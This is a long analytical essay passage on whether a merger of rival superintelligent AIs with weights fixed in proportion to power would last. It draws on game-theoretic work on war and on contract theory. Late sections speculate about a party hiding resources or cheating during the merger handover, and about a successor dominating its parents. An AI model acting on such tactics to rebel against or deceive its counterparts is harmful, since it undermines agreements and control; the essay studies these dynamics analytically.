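War is avoidable here, however, because it depends on A taking all of the surplus, meaning everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell asks how much the rising side can credibly offer, which is limited by what that side could get by force. After the shift A can always secure 0.7 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less, but it can accept exactly that. B would then get up to 1 now and 0.3 per period later, worth 6.7 in total, which is more than 6. B will therefore wait if A's later share is between 0.7 and about 0.74. Under the nearest-edge rule, B would keep its 0.4 this period and get 0.3 afterwards, worth 6.1, just enough to keep the peace. The same shift in power leads to war or to a small adjustment, depending on which settlement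 the two sides expect.

Powell's condition for when war is certain, however they bargain, is

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > T − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

where T is the value of the whole stream and M_A(t) and M_B(t) are what A and B can secure by fighting at time t. The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period. The right side is the surplus. In the example, M_A is 10 now and 14 next period, and M_B is 6 now. The left side is 0.95 × 14 − 10 = 3.3 and the right side is 20 − 16 = 4, so the condition doesn't hold. If A's chance rose to 0.85, the left side would be 4.25 and no bargain could prevent war.

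For very patient agents, the condition becomes that A's chance of winning rises by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Above this same threshold, no fixed share holds both before and after a shift.

The condition depends on the shift per period, so speed matters as much as size. Powell's later essay, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, gives a simpler version in which the rising side makes all the offers and keeps the whole surplus. Each period it has to give the other side enough to make up for the strength that side loses by waiting, and it can't give more than that period's yield. With the numbers above, A would have to give B 4.1 in the first period to make up for a jump from 0.6 to 0.8, but it has only 1.

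If the same rise happens evenly over six periods, A gives B about 0.93 of the yield in the first period, a little less in each of the next five, and 0.1 from then on. B gets its 0.3 on average, and there is no war. So the side that is losing power can receive nearly all of the yield for a while, which is about as far from tracking power as a division can be.

Powell notes that loans or outside help would let the rising side give more up front, but two AIs with no third party have nobody to borrow from. He also admits that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, which may look suspicious because a state that sees its rival growing can usually put more of its own resources into arms. An AI that can improve itself might grow stronger faster than any state has. AIs might also renegotiate faster, which would make each period shorter and the shift within it smaller. The speed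 of growth relative to the speed of renegotiation would matter more than either speed alone.

President Eisenhower considered something like B's choice in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. In a letter to his Secretary of State, which Powell quotes, Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever would drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, so a motive for preventive war can exist without leading to one.

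Power can also shift inside one of the parties. In another of Powell's models, a state has two factions, and winning a war makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in power. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a sixth of the resource. A as a whole would accept half the resource, and B would concede up to two thirds. But suppose the ruling faction takes 80% of whatever A gets if it keeps power and 20% if it loses power, and expects a 50% chance of keeping power in peace and a 90% chance after a victory. It will then refuse any share for A below 74%, which is more than B would concede, so there is war even though the balance between A and B hasn't changed. An AI that consisted of many copies with different aims might have the same problem.

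The rising side may be the one that starts the war. Kim and Morrow modelled its choice in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). They argue that war does not become likely just because a dissatisfied state draws level with the leading one. If both can see the shift coming, the leading state will meet the other's demands as it rises, and grievances won't build up. A predictable rise to 70%, 100% or 130% of the declining state's strength should therefore affect demands in the same way. They find that war becomes likelier as its expected cost falls. For typical values of the model's variables, the rising state is also more willing to fight if it likes risk more or is less satisfied with what it has.

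Fearon objects that in Kim and Morrow's model the declining state can attack only after the other has challenged it, which rules out preventive war, and that the two states never bargain explicitly. So we can't use the model to tell whether B would attack first. Kim and Morrow do describe a rising agent that fights because it likes risk or has a poor share, so A's attitude to risk matters as well as its power.

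### When the shares themselves bring power

So far A's strength has changed for reasons outside the agreement. But the parties may be dividing things they would also fight with, such as land, factories or computers. Fearon (1996) studied this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using a model of two states that divide territory. In each period state A announces a new division, and state B accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Fearon asked whether B would fight over a small concession because it would lead to larger ones.

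In his model, a shift in power doesn't lead to war as long as neither side likes gambling, the territory can be divided as finely as they like, and a small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength. A takes thin slices, each just small enough that B would rather lose it than fight. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, war does B damage equivalent to 0.1 of the territory per period, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Then A gains 0.005 of the territory each period and, starting from a share of 0.6, takes 80 periods to absorb all of B's. If A's power had stayed fixed at 0.6, A would have taken a share of 0.7 straight away and stopped. B resists more when each concession weakens it, so it loses that first 0.1 over 20 periods instead of at once, but it keeps losing territory after that.

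This case is awkward for the strong reading of the realist argument because when a party's power equals its share, every division matches power. So the realist rule can't be used to choose between divisions, and following it doesn't stop the slide. But the slide depends on A alone making the proposals, since B would absorb A if B made them. Fearon conjectures that if both had to agree to any change, a division that neither side would fight to escape would last.

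If power doesn't simply equal the share, the outcome depends on how much a little extra territory improves the odds around an even split:

- If an extra 0.1 of territory adds only 0.05 to A's chance of winning, the division moves towards a stable point from almost anywhere. With the costs above, that point is a share of 0.7 for A, at which its chance of winning is 0.6.
- If an extra 0.1 of territory adds 0.2 to A's chance, there is a tipping point at 0.4. Above it, A takes slice after slice until B is gone. Below it, A has to make concessions until it has almost nothing left.

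Fearon shows that the general pattern holds no matter who makes the offers, for any way of bargaining in which both sides can choose war in every period, provided that the division keeps moving in one direction. When extra territory matters little, sides that start roughly equal stay roughly equal. When it matters a lot and one side starts well ahead, the other is eliminated or nearly so.

War can break out when a small concession would make one side suddenly much stronger. Fearon's examples are mountain passes and rivers, where the next slice of land gives its owner a sudden advantage. If A would already rather fight than keep its current share, B has to concede something, but any concession gives A that advantage, so B may prefer to fight. In Fearon's model, a jump in strength of any size is enough to cause war if the parties are patient. Powell objects that this is because the losses from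 war in that model become negligible relative to the future as patience grows. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction d of the resource, war is certain only if A's chance of winning jumps by at least d/(1 − d). For example, if war destroys a fifth of the resource, the jump must be at least 0.25. For AIs, a chip factory or a decisive weapon might give its owner a similar sudden advantage, and a merger that hands over such things one at a time would create these jumps.

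### A successor that changes its own weights

A merged agent's weights can also change because its makers designed them to. Critch showed that if the parties have different beliefs, an efficient successor has to shift its priorities towards the party that predicts better. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will give the cake to one of them or split it. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

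No fixed weights produce this policy. With fixed weights, the robot ignores the cake's colour: it gives Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds. To get the better outcome, the robot has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then observes. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets all of it.

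These shifts do not depend on strength. Suppose A and B have square-root utilities and starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which give A 69% of the resource. The successor then observes something that B had thought twice as likely as A had. A's weight falls to 0.43 and its share to 36%. After another such observation, A's weight is 0.27 and its share is 12%. If A still has a 0.6 chance of winning, a war that destroyed nothing would be worth as much to it as a guaranteed 36%. A signed willingly because it expected to win these bets, but it would now rather fight.

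Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem in passing. They expect contracts with built-in bets to be more attractive, provided the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Critch also says his theorem leaves out what each party could get without an agreement, so a machine that served one player and ignored the other would pass his test of efficiency.

A party's weight could even fall as its power grows. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that its own strength will grow, B thinks the chance is 80%, and A's strength does grow. Because B predicted better, the successor multiplies A's weight of 0.6 by 0.5 and B's weight of 0.4 by 0.8. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, A's weight is 0.48.

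If the parties have the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, so an efficient successor would keep its original weights however much the balance of power shifted. Two superintelligent agents that had shared all their evidence might be in this position, though nobody knows whether they would agree. The realist expects the weights to follow power instead. The two predictions differ because Critch's theorem is about what the parties would choose if the machine were sure to carry it out.

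### Whether weights fixed at signing still follow power

Proposals to merge AIs with weights in proportion to power, such as Alexander's, usually assume that the weights are calculated once, before the merger. If the successor's weights are set at 60-40 and A's chance of winning later rises to 0.8, it isn't clear in what sense those weights still follow power.

The 60-40 split exactly matched the balance of power at signing. But the realist argument gives no reason to match that balance, because what A can get by breaking the agreement depends on how strong A is when it breaks it. The 60-40 split failed, while a 70-30 split would have lasted.

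The parties could try to base the weights on a forecast of power. If both expect A's chance to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, they could agree on 70-30 from the start. These weights don't match A's chance before or after the rise, but they last because they are at the edge of the acceptable range both times. Whether A would sign before its rise depends on the entry constraint, and this matters most when signing is irrevocable.

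The other possibility is that the weights must follow power as it changes. A successor with fixed weights can't do that, so the parties would have to build one that keeps estimating who would win a war between them, even after it had taken over the assets they would have fought with. Such a successor would also reward them for arming. If the share tracks power exactly, every 0.1 that A adds to its chance of winning brings it another 0.1 of the resource, and B has the same incentive. Yet one of the main reasons to merge was to save the resources that would have gone into weapons. Under the nearest-edge rule, A gains nothing by raising its chance from 0.6 to 0.7 but does gain by raising it further, so the rule weakens the incentive to arm without removing it.

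## Buchanan and Gauthier on whether agreements made under coercion last

A division that follows power starts from what each party could win by force, and so does one that moves only to the nearest edge of the self-enforcing range. Contract theorists, who explain or justify social rules by asking what people would agree to, have argued about whether an agreement with that starting point can last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory of this kind has to describe the parties and the initial situation they bargain from. The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier both assumed that the parties look after their own interests, but they disagreed about whether the initial situation should include what the parties gained by force.

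### Disarming from the natural distribution

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the American economist James Buchanan wanted to explain how legal rights could emerge among self-interested people who aren't equals. He imagined two people who share an island and have no law. Each divides their effort between producing goods, stealing, and guarding what they have, until neither can do better by changing the mix. Buchanan calls what each ends up with the natural distribution, a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. Neither has a right to anything yet, but both know roughly what they will end up with, which gives them a starting point for bargaining.

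Both would be better off if they spent less on theft and guarding, so they agree to disarm. This agreement only limits what they do to each other, and neither has yet accepted that the other is entitled to anything.

Someone who produces little may reject a rule that each keeps what they produce, because they can gain more by stealing. Suppose B could produce 2 alone but gets 5 by stealing from A. B will refuse a rule against theft unless A first hands over something worth at least 3. Buchanan concludes that some redistribution may have to come before property rights. If one side is much stronger, the deal may be what he calls a slave contract, in which the weak produce goods for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. Both sides gain, because they spend less on fighting.

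Each party would still like to cheat. In one of Buchanan's examples, A gets 19 and B gets 7 if both respect the agreement, and they get 9 and 2 if neither does. A could get 22 by cheating alone, and B could get 11. But if the victim didn't retaliate, it would get only 3 if it were A, or 1 if it were B, so both would retaliate, and both know it. Even fairly impatient parties will then keep the agreement, as long as δ, the weight they put on the next period, is at least 0.44.

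In a large group, one person's cheating has little effect on what the others do, so the members need an enforcer. Buchanan assigns this role to the state, which he compares to a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. Two superintelligent rivals with no third party are closer to his two-person case, where only the threat of a return to anarchy enforces the agreement.

In Buchanan's view, the natural distribution, meaning what each person would have under anarchy, persists beneath the legal order, and people's beliefs about it change. Suppose it gives A 10 and B 2, net of what they spend on theft and guarding. Disarming is worth 5 to each, so they move to 15 and 7. Later, A comes to believe that anarchy would now give each of them 6. Buchanan thinks A may then see that its 15 is vulnerable and willingly accept 13 and 9, so that the order survives.

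Buchanan uses the phrase "renegotiation expectations" for what people think they would get if everyone bargained again. The further the existing terms are from those expectations, the more people will break the terms and the more enforcement will cost.

### How close this comes to the realist argument

Buchanan accepts most of the realist's argument. His two parties keep the agreement because they fear a return to conflict, and whether they keep it depends on how strong they are now, not how strong they were when they signed. He also expects the terms to change when the parties' strength does. But his figures don't support the strong reading, that only shares equal to power last.

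| | A | B | A's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution at first | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| First agreement | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Natural distribution after the shift | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Agreement after the shift | 13 | 9 | 59% |
| Equal split of the gains after the shift | 11 | 11 | 50% |

The natural distribution is what each side has left after the costs of conflict, so it corresponds to the breakdown payoff, p − c, not to power. The first agreement gives B almost a third of the total, although B had only a sixth in anarchy. After the shift, dividing the gains equally again would give each side 11, but Buchanan's split of 13 and 9 moves only halfway there from the first agreement.

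B also has no reason to break the old agreement, which gives it 7 when anarchy would give it 6. Any division of the 22 that gives each side at least 6 would hold, including 15 to 7, so under the nearest-edge rule nothing would change. A might still concede something, because A would lose 9 in a breakdown and B only 1, which gives A much more to fear from B's bluffs and misjudgements. This is a good reason for A to be generous, much like the reason in Powell's model where neither side knows the other's costs, but it doesn't show that the old terms would fail.

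An enforcer weakens the link to power further. In Buchanan's three-person version, the natural distribution, which is what people would get under anarchy, is 10, 2 and 2. Under an agreement with an enforcer, they get 15, 7 and 7. Strengths then shift until anarchy would give everyone 6, but A concedes nothing as long as A trusts the enforcer. Buchanan worries that the enforcer may become less willing to punish violations as the legal terms move away from the natural distribution. He admits that a determined enough government can maintain almost any set of rights, though it then works for the people those rights favour. He thinks a democratic government would find this increasingly hard.

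Agreements also weaken when people inherit them, since the children never gave their word. Buchanan illustrates this with violations rising from 0.001% to 0.01% of all behaviour for the same spending on enforcement. The children have the same economic motive for cheating as their parents, so the whole effect comes from a loss of moral commitment and from terms that may no longer match what the children could negotiate. The first cause would not affect the realist's agents, who have no moral commitment to lose.

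### The masters and the slaves

The philosopher David Gauthier sees the slave contract as the weak point in this account. In the seventh chapter of *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he uses a parable about masters and slaves to reject the idea that bargaining should start from the outcome of conflict. The masters live off the slaves' work but have to pay for the force that compels it, and the slaves suffer that force. Everyone would gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves went on serving voluntarily, so they agree to do this. But once the masters have given up force, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving.

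Numbers make the parable easier to compare with Buchanan's examples. Suppose a slave's work yields 10. The slave keeps 2 and suffers harm worth 1, while the master takes 8 and spends 3 on force. The slave is left with 1 and the master with 5. Ending the force saves 4, and if they divide this equally, the slave gets 3 and the master 7. Both gain by signing, but the former slave can now stop serving and keep all 10.

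The agreement meets the entry constraint but fails the compliance constraint, because its terms reflect the masters' power to coerce and the agreement itself removes that power. The realist expects the stronger side to overturn terms that are too generous to the weaker side, but here the weaker side overturns terms that favor the stronger one too much, even though those terms followed power on the day everyone signed.

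Gauthier also rejects the economist John Harsanyi's proposed baseline, in which bargaining starts from the threats each side could make against the other. Gauthier bases his own on a condition he calls the proviso, which he adapted from John Locke by way of the philosopher Robert Nozick. Under the proviso, you may not better your own position through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than they could expect to be if you weren't there.

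Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, explains what the proviso implies. It forbids harming people but not failing to help them. People have a right to their own bodies and abilities. Anyone who makes others worse off owes them enough compensation to leave them no worse off. Exclusive ownership of land is acceptable because it can benefit everybody. The proviso doesn't make people equal, since those who can produce more start with more.

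It does rule out any reward for skill at taking things. The thief B, who can produce 2 and steal 5, starts from 2, and A owes B nothing for agreeing to stop stealing. In the parable, the slave starts from 10 and the master from whatever the master can produce alone. They can still trade, but the slave will accept only terms worth at least 10.

*Morals by Agreement: The Lockean Proviso* (2009), a blog post about Gauthier's chapter, quotes him on a person who seizes your goods and then offers a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply". He calls this disposition narrow compliance. A narrowly compliant agent keeps agreements whose terms are roughly fair and doesn't feel bound by other agreements.

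It isn't obvious why a self-interested agent would want to be like this. In the post's reconstruction of the argument, a society based on cooperation has to exclude people who break their agreements, because nobody could rationally make agreements with them. It also has to exclude people who gain at others' expense, because they make it irrational for the others to take part. An agent that kept every deal that was better than no deal would also be an attractive target, since anyone could rob it and then offer to stop in return for payment.

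### When the coercion can come back

The parable depends on the masters losing their power permanently. If the masters still have their whips, the former slaves have to consider what will happen when they stop working.

Suppose a former slave can keep 10 per period until the master restores coercion, and 1 per period afterward. Staying is worth 3 per period. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, if the master needs four periods to restore coercion, leaving is worth about 2.7 per period on average, so the slave stays. If the master needs five, leaving is worth slightly more than 3, so the slave leaves. An agreement made under coercion can therefore last if coercion can return quickly. Buchanan's two-person case assumes it can, because either party can end the agreement and return to the natural distribution at any time.

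Even a quick return to force may not be enough if the master would rather make a new deal than use force again. If every walkout leads to a new deal on the same terms, the slave loses nothing by walking out, and the old terms fail however fast the master can act.

Gauthier claims that cooperation without the proviso "tends to be unstable", not that unfair agreements always fail. Such cooperation depends on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology, all of which can last a long time. According to the blog post, he also concedes that people will go along with an unfair deal if it is better than nothing. The post's example is that South Africans could end apartheid without first undoing every act of colonialism. He further concedes that where some people have a large technological advantage, it may not be rational for them to cooperate with the others rather than coerce them, so the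 proviso applies only between equals.

That concession matters a lot for rival AIs. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B has 0.4, they are perhaps equal enough for the proviso to apply. If A has a 0.99 chance and would lose little by fighting, Gauthier's theory gives A no reason to hold back, and he and the realist predict the same outcome.

### Fairness needs an agreed starting point

Lehning objects that the people in Gauthier's theory never agree to the rights they bargain from. Each person simply arrives with natural assets, whereas people in Buchanan's theory settle their rights by contract. Lehning thinks Gauthier's theory would be stronger with two agreements, one to define the rights and a later one to divide the gains from cooperation. He adds that any unfairness in the starting position will probably carry through to the outcome.

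His objection is about justice, but it also raises a problem for stability. Suppose A thinks 60% is its fair share and will accept no less than 57%, while B thinks an equal split is fair and will give A no more than 53%. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.1, both would prefer any A share between 50% and 70% to fighting. Two agents that cared only about payoffs could settle, but these two will fight or go without a deal. Narrow compliance makes agreements more reliable only when the parties roughly agree on what is fair.

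AIs in a fixed universe may find Gauthier's proviso hard to apply. Its baseline is what each AI would have if the other weren't there. A paperclip maker alone in the universe could turn all of it into paperclips, and a thumbtack maker could turn all of it into thumbtacks, so they can't both start from their baselines. If the AIs grow up in different galaxies, each can at least point to what it had before they met, but two AIs that appear on the same planet in the same year have no such history.

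The philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that narrow compliance benefits an agent only if the agent has the right expectations of others. Koons (1994) discusses their objection in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. If B is certain to refuse A any more than 55%, A does better to take 55% than to insist on 60% and get 50% from a war, but if B will give way, A does better to insist. The same reasoning applies to B, so several standards of fairness could each be stable once everyone expects them. Koons offers an amended definition of narrow compliance that he thinks solves the problem.

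If the objection is right, narrow compliance can last as a convention once it exists, but rational agents could also end up with a harsher convention. This still weakens the strong reading of the realist argument, because nothing singles out a standard based on power as the one that agents must come to expect.

### Which condition a merger meets

Buchanan's argument applies only while someone can still threaten a return to conflict, and Gauthier's only when coercion has ended and the disadvantaged party can stop cooperating. In the merger Dai described, A and B transfer everything they own to a successor and shut down. After that, neither can threaten the other or withhold anything from it.

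The former slaves could break their agreement because it required them to turn up for work every morning. A party to a merger carries out its side once, by handing over its assets. Buchanan distinguishes claims on people's skills from claims on things, since a skill's owner may have to act before anybody else can benefit from it, while a field can be used without its owner's help. A successor that has A's and B's hardware, energy and raw materials doesn't need their cooperation. If it still depended on work that only B could do, the parable would apply to it.

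Suppose A and B develop far apart and then meet. A holds 0.45 of the resource and B holds 0.55, but A has better weapons and a 0.6 chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 0.1. If they bargain as in Buchanan's example, they start from what each expects from war, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and split the 0.2 they save by not fighting, so A gets 0.6. Under Gauthier's proviso, A can't count what it could seize, so it gets 0.45 plus part of whatever they gain by pooling their resources. The table leaves out that gain.

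| What A and B can still do after signing | A's share is 0.6, based on force | A's share is 0.45, based on the proviso |
|---|---|---|
| Fight at the original odds | holds | fails, since A expects 0.5 from a war |
| Leave with what they brought, but not fight | fails, since B could leave with 0.55 | holds |
| Neither fight nor leave | holds | holds |

Buchanan's theory fits the first row and Gauthier's parable fits the second. A finished merger belongs in the third, where both divisions last, as would almost any other. So stability after signing gives no reason to prefer weights based on power to weights based on fairness, or the reverse.

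But Gauthier's terms are harder to reach than to keep, because A can still fight when it decides whether to sign. If A could get 0.5 from a war, it won't sign for 0.45 unless it already accepts something like the proviso, or the gains from pooling are worth at least another 0.05 to it.

Gauthier's idea that agents can commit themselves to complying matters most during the handover, because the parties merge only once and neither can punish the other in later rounds. Suppose A gets a share of 0.6 if it hands over its assets honestly, 0.9 if it cheats undetected, and 0.5 if there is no merger. If B always recognises an honest partner, A does better by being honest as long as its cheating would fool B less than a quarter of the time. If B gets 0.4 from an honest merger and 0.3 without one, and could also grab 0.9 by cheating, A must be fooled less than a sixth of the time. This leaves out the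 risk that the other side cheats first. AIs that can inspect each other's code might be better than people at recognising honest partners, although Dai expected existing code to be harder to check than new code.

Either party could also hide some resources before the handover, which would bring back a version of Buchanan's threat. The rebel would then be fighting the successor, which holds nearly everything, so the original odds would no longer matter. If A's hidden reserve gave it a 5% chance of winning and it would lose 0.01 by fighting, A would expect 0.04 from rebelling. If the same were true of B, any division that gave each side at least 0.04 would hold. According to the blog post on Gauthier's proviso, a government is in much the same position towards its citizens as a technologically superior group is towards everyone else, and Gauthier's argument seems to make it rational for the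 government to coerce them. A successor would have that advantage over any surviving parent.

An agent with fixed weights would come close to the enforcer Buchanan wanted. He wrote that ideal enforcement might be "mechanically programmed in advance", with no decisions to make except whether someone has broken the rules. He didn't think real states worked that way, because people run them. An agent with fixed weights might, since it would have no sympathy with either side beyond what its makers gave it.

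A looser merger, like the AI Futures Project's mix of American and Chinese copies, wouldn't have this advantage, because the copies enforcing the terms would each come from one of the two sides. If the American copies became far more capable than the Chinese ones, they might grow less willing to enforce the old terms, much as Buchanan expected of a government whose laws no longer matched the strength of its citizens.

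## What peace settlements and constitutions show

Testing the realist argument on real settlements requires knowing what each side gets from a settlement and what it could get by fighting. Powell found that what each side gets is hard to measure, and nobody can observe how a war that never happened would have ended, so researchers use stand-ins for both.

### Peace after wars between states

If terms have to follow power, peace should fail when power shifts and the terms stay the same. The political scientist Suzanne Werner studied wars between states from 1816 to 1992 in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) and found that changes in the two sides' relative strength after a war significantly affected how long the peace lasted. This result fits the realist argument but doesn't distinguish the strong reading from the weak one, because a large enough shift in power upsets an agreement under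 either.

In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) argued that monitoring and penalties will often fail to keep the peace if one side believes another war would bring it better terms. Ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure, which they call "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles before them had produced consistent results, which made the right terms easier to see.

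This is probably the best historical evidence for the realist, though a disagreement about the odds could produce the same pattern. Suppose an outside power stops a war at a 55-45 split when A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and fighting would cost each side 0.1. That split is inside the self-enforcing range. But if each side has won some battles, A may still put its chance at 0.75, expect 0.65 from another war, and attack. The ceasefire then fails even though its terms were inside the range, because the war ended before A learned its true chance of winning. Outsiders may also press hardest for a ceasefire in the wars that are most likely to start again.

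The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna put more weight on the agreements. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she argued that former enemies can make peace last by changing each other's incentives, reducing uncertainty about intentions and managing accidents. She found that stronger agreements lasted longer, even after she controlled for relative strength and for how decisively the war had ended. In *Peace Time*, she argues that demilitarised zones, dispute commissions, peacekeepers and outside guarantees can all help. Her data cover 48 ceasefires between 1946 and 1997. After 21 of them, the same two states had fought another war by the start of 1998.

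Her conclusion is compatible with the weak reading, because such measures can widen the range of terms that hold. In the earlier case, where a surprise grab brings 0.9 for one period and δ is 0.8, the only division that held gave A 0.58. If a demilitarised zone cuts the value of a grab to 0.6, any share for A from 0.52 to 0.64 holds.

*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. This conflicts with Fortna's result, which may be partly because there are so few cases. Of Fortna's 48 ceasefires, 19 come from the wars between Israel and its neighbours, so a few decisions about how to count them could change the result.

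Lo and colleagues found that peace lasted longer when the victor replaced the loser's government. The effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet but not if it was a democracy. A victor that changes the other side's government may also change what that side wants, whereas step 3 of the realist argument assumes that a party will always want whatever it could win. West Germany and Japan became rich again within a generation of 1945 and didn't try to overturn the settlement by force. But they also had American troops on their soil, so we can't tell from their restraint how much their aims had changed.

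Peace of this kind can coexist with bad relations. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* concludes, from a new dataset and a study of the Congo Wars, that when one state overthrows another's government, relations between them worsen more often than they improve. According to a review on H-Diplo, a forum for historians of diplomacy, quantitative work shows that imposed regime change also greatly increases the risk of civil war. Some of these countries may have stayed at peace with the victor because they were fighting at home.

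### A mismatch between military and political power

*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) models the kind of gap the realist worries about, between a side's military power, which is its chance of winning a war, and its political power, which is its control over the institutions that divide things up in peacetime. In the basic model, a side's political power is its share of what is divided, and only war can change it. The division is therefore rigid, as it would be under a successor with fixed weights, except that the two sides can still fight.

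The cost of fighting is the same for both sides and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both sides know the cost before they decide whether to attack. If they care only about the present, a side attacks when the cost is less than its chance of winning minus its share. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and a share of 0.5, the probability of war is 0.1, and only A has a reason to attack. If A's share is 0.6, there is no war.

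Powell's 1996 model also gives a 9% risk for this gap, but for a different reason, since the two sides here know the cost of war and can't change the terms. In both models, the risk disappears if war always costs more than the gap.

The results change when the sides look ahead. Herrera and colleagues add a second period and allow the first war to be inconclusive. Its winner then gets a larger share and a better chance of winning the next war. The table gives the probability of a war in the first period when A's chance of winning is 0.6. These figures are based on the assumption that an inconclusive victory raises the winner's share and chance of winning, each by half its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, so a side at 0.6 goes to 0.8 if it wins and 0.4 if it loses.

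| Type of war | A's share is 0.6 | A's share is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always decisive | 0% | 20% |
| Never decisive in the first period | 8% | 10% |

When wars are inconclusive, a division that matches power exactly is only slightly safer in the first period than an equal split. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and gaining 0.2, and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.2, so war gains it an average of 0.04 in each of the two periods. A therefore attacks whenever the cost of war is below 0.08.

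When wars are decisive, a division that matches power removes the risk of war, and an equal split is dangerous. This case favors the realist more, and is perhaps more relevant, since a war between two superintelligent systems might well eliminate one of them. Whether or not wars are decisive, the matching division is also safer over both periods, because an equal split leaves A with a reason to attack in the second.

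Inconclusive wars are more likely to continue if political power was divided more unequally than military power at the start, and if the side with too little political power is also the stronger one militarily. Herrera and colleagues give the Houthi movement in Yemen as an example. The Houthis had long faced political and economic discrimination, and they grew much stronger when military units loyal to the former president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, joined their side. They started a civil war in 2014. The government also faced separatists in the south, and it couldn't concede much to either group without upsetting the other.

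In a further version, the two sides bargain over the division, and either can respond to an offer with force. Political power is now a side's chance of making the first proposal. Provided that they are impatient enough for the threat of force to be credible, A's expected share is

x = p + (2q − 1)c

where p is A's chance of winning, q is its political power and c is the cost of war to each side. If p is 0.6 and c is 0.1, A gets 0.5 when it has no political power and 0.7 when it has all of it. These are the two ends of the self-enforcing range. Military power sets the range, and institutions decide where in the range the parties settle, which is the weak reading almost to the letter. War is still possible in the first of the two periods, because the sides can't agree in advance on how they will use the power that an inconclusive war would give them.

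### How large the mismatch effect is

To see whether the pattern appears in practice, Herrera and colleagues studied 325 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2011. They measured a country's military power by its share of the pair's troops and its political power by its share of the pair's combined GDP. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a conflict starting changed with the mismatch, which is the difference between the two shares. The odds ratio was 8.9 without controls and between 8.0 and 12.0 with three alternative sets of controls, which included alliances, earlier wars, population and mountainous terrain.

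The odds ratio of 9 compares a pair with no mismatch to a pair in which one country has all the troops and the other has all the GDP. For realistic gaps the effect is much smaller. Without controls, the estimates imply that a pair with no mismatch has about a 4.8% chance of starting a conflict in a given year. That chance rises to about 5.9% with a gap of 0.1 and to 8.8% with a gap of 0.3. A mismatch makes conflict more likely, but most badly matched neighbours still avoid it in most years.

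There are reasons to be careful even with these numbers. The conflicts come from a dataset of militarised disputes, which includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. GDP is also a weak stand-in for political power, since a country can have a large economy without its neighbour having conceded anything to it. Causation could also run the other way, since a country that expects trouble with its neighbour will build an army that is large for its economy. Herrera and colleagues present the results as correlations and leave causation to later work.

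The same data include figures from before and after the fighting for 725 conflicts. In 719 of them, the country whose share of troops exceeded its share of economic power at the start was still in that position at the end. The gap may have narrowed in some cases, but this result counts against the view that war brings terms into line with power.

### Unions that give small members extra weight

Some unions give their small members far more influence than their size would justify, and a few of these unions have lasted for a very long time. Every American state elects two senators, although Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790 and California had 68 times as many as Wyoming in 2020. The nine most populous states have just over half of the country's people and elect 18 of the 100 senators. Since 1789, Article V of the Constitution has forbidden any amendment that takes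 away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

The large states have not overturned this, although on a simple version of the realist argument they would have done so long ago. That version equates population with power. But California has no army it could use against Wyoming, and if it tried to leave, it would face the federal government. Its breakdown payoff has little to do with its 39.5 million people.

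The small states also had bargaining power. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that preceded the Constitution, each state had one vote and every state had to approve any amendment. If the talks in 1787 failed, Delaware would keep a vote equal to Virginia's. The large states wanted a stronger union and had to make concessions to get the small states' consent. In the terms of the merger debate, the Senate reflects the entry constraint, and the small states' payoff without a deal was high because of the voting rules, not force.

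Members' interest in staying has not always been enough to hold the union together. Southern leaders wanted as many slave states as free ones, to keep half the Senate even as the North's population grew faster. They lost that balance when California joined as a free state in 1850, and eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861. The South expected to lose more influence and chose to break away first, much as B does when it expects A to grow stronger. The Union then kept the South by force. Equal votes in the Senate survived the war, but a union that enforces its terms with an army is closer to Buchanan's state with an enforcer than to two rivals with nobody above them.

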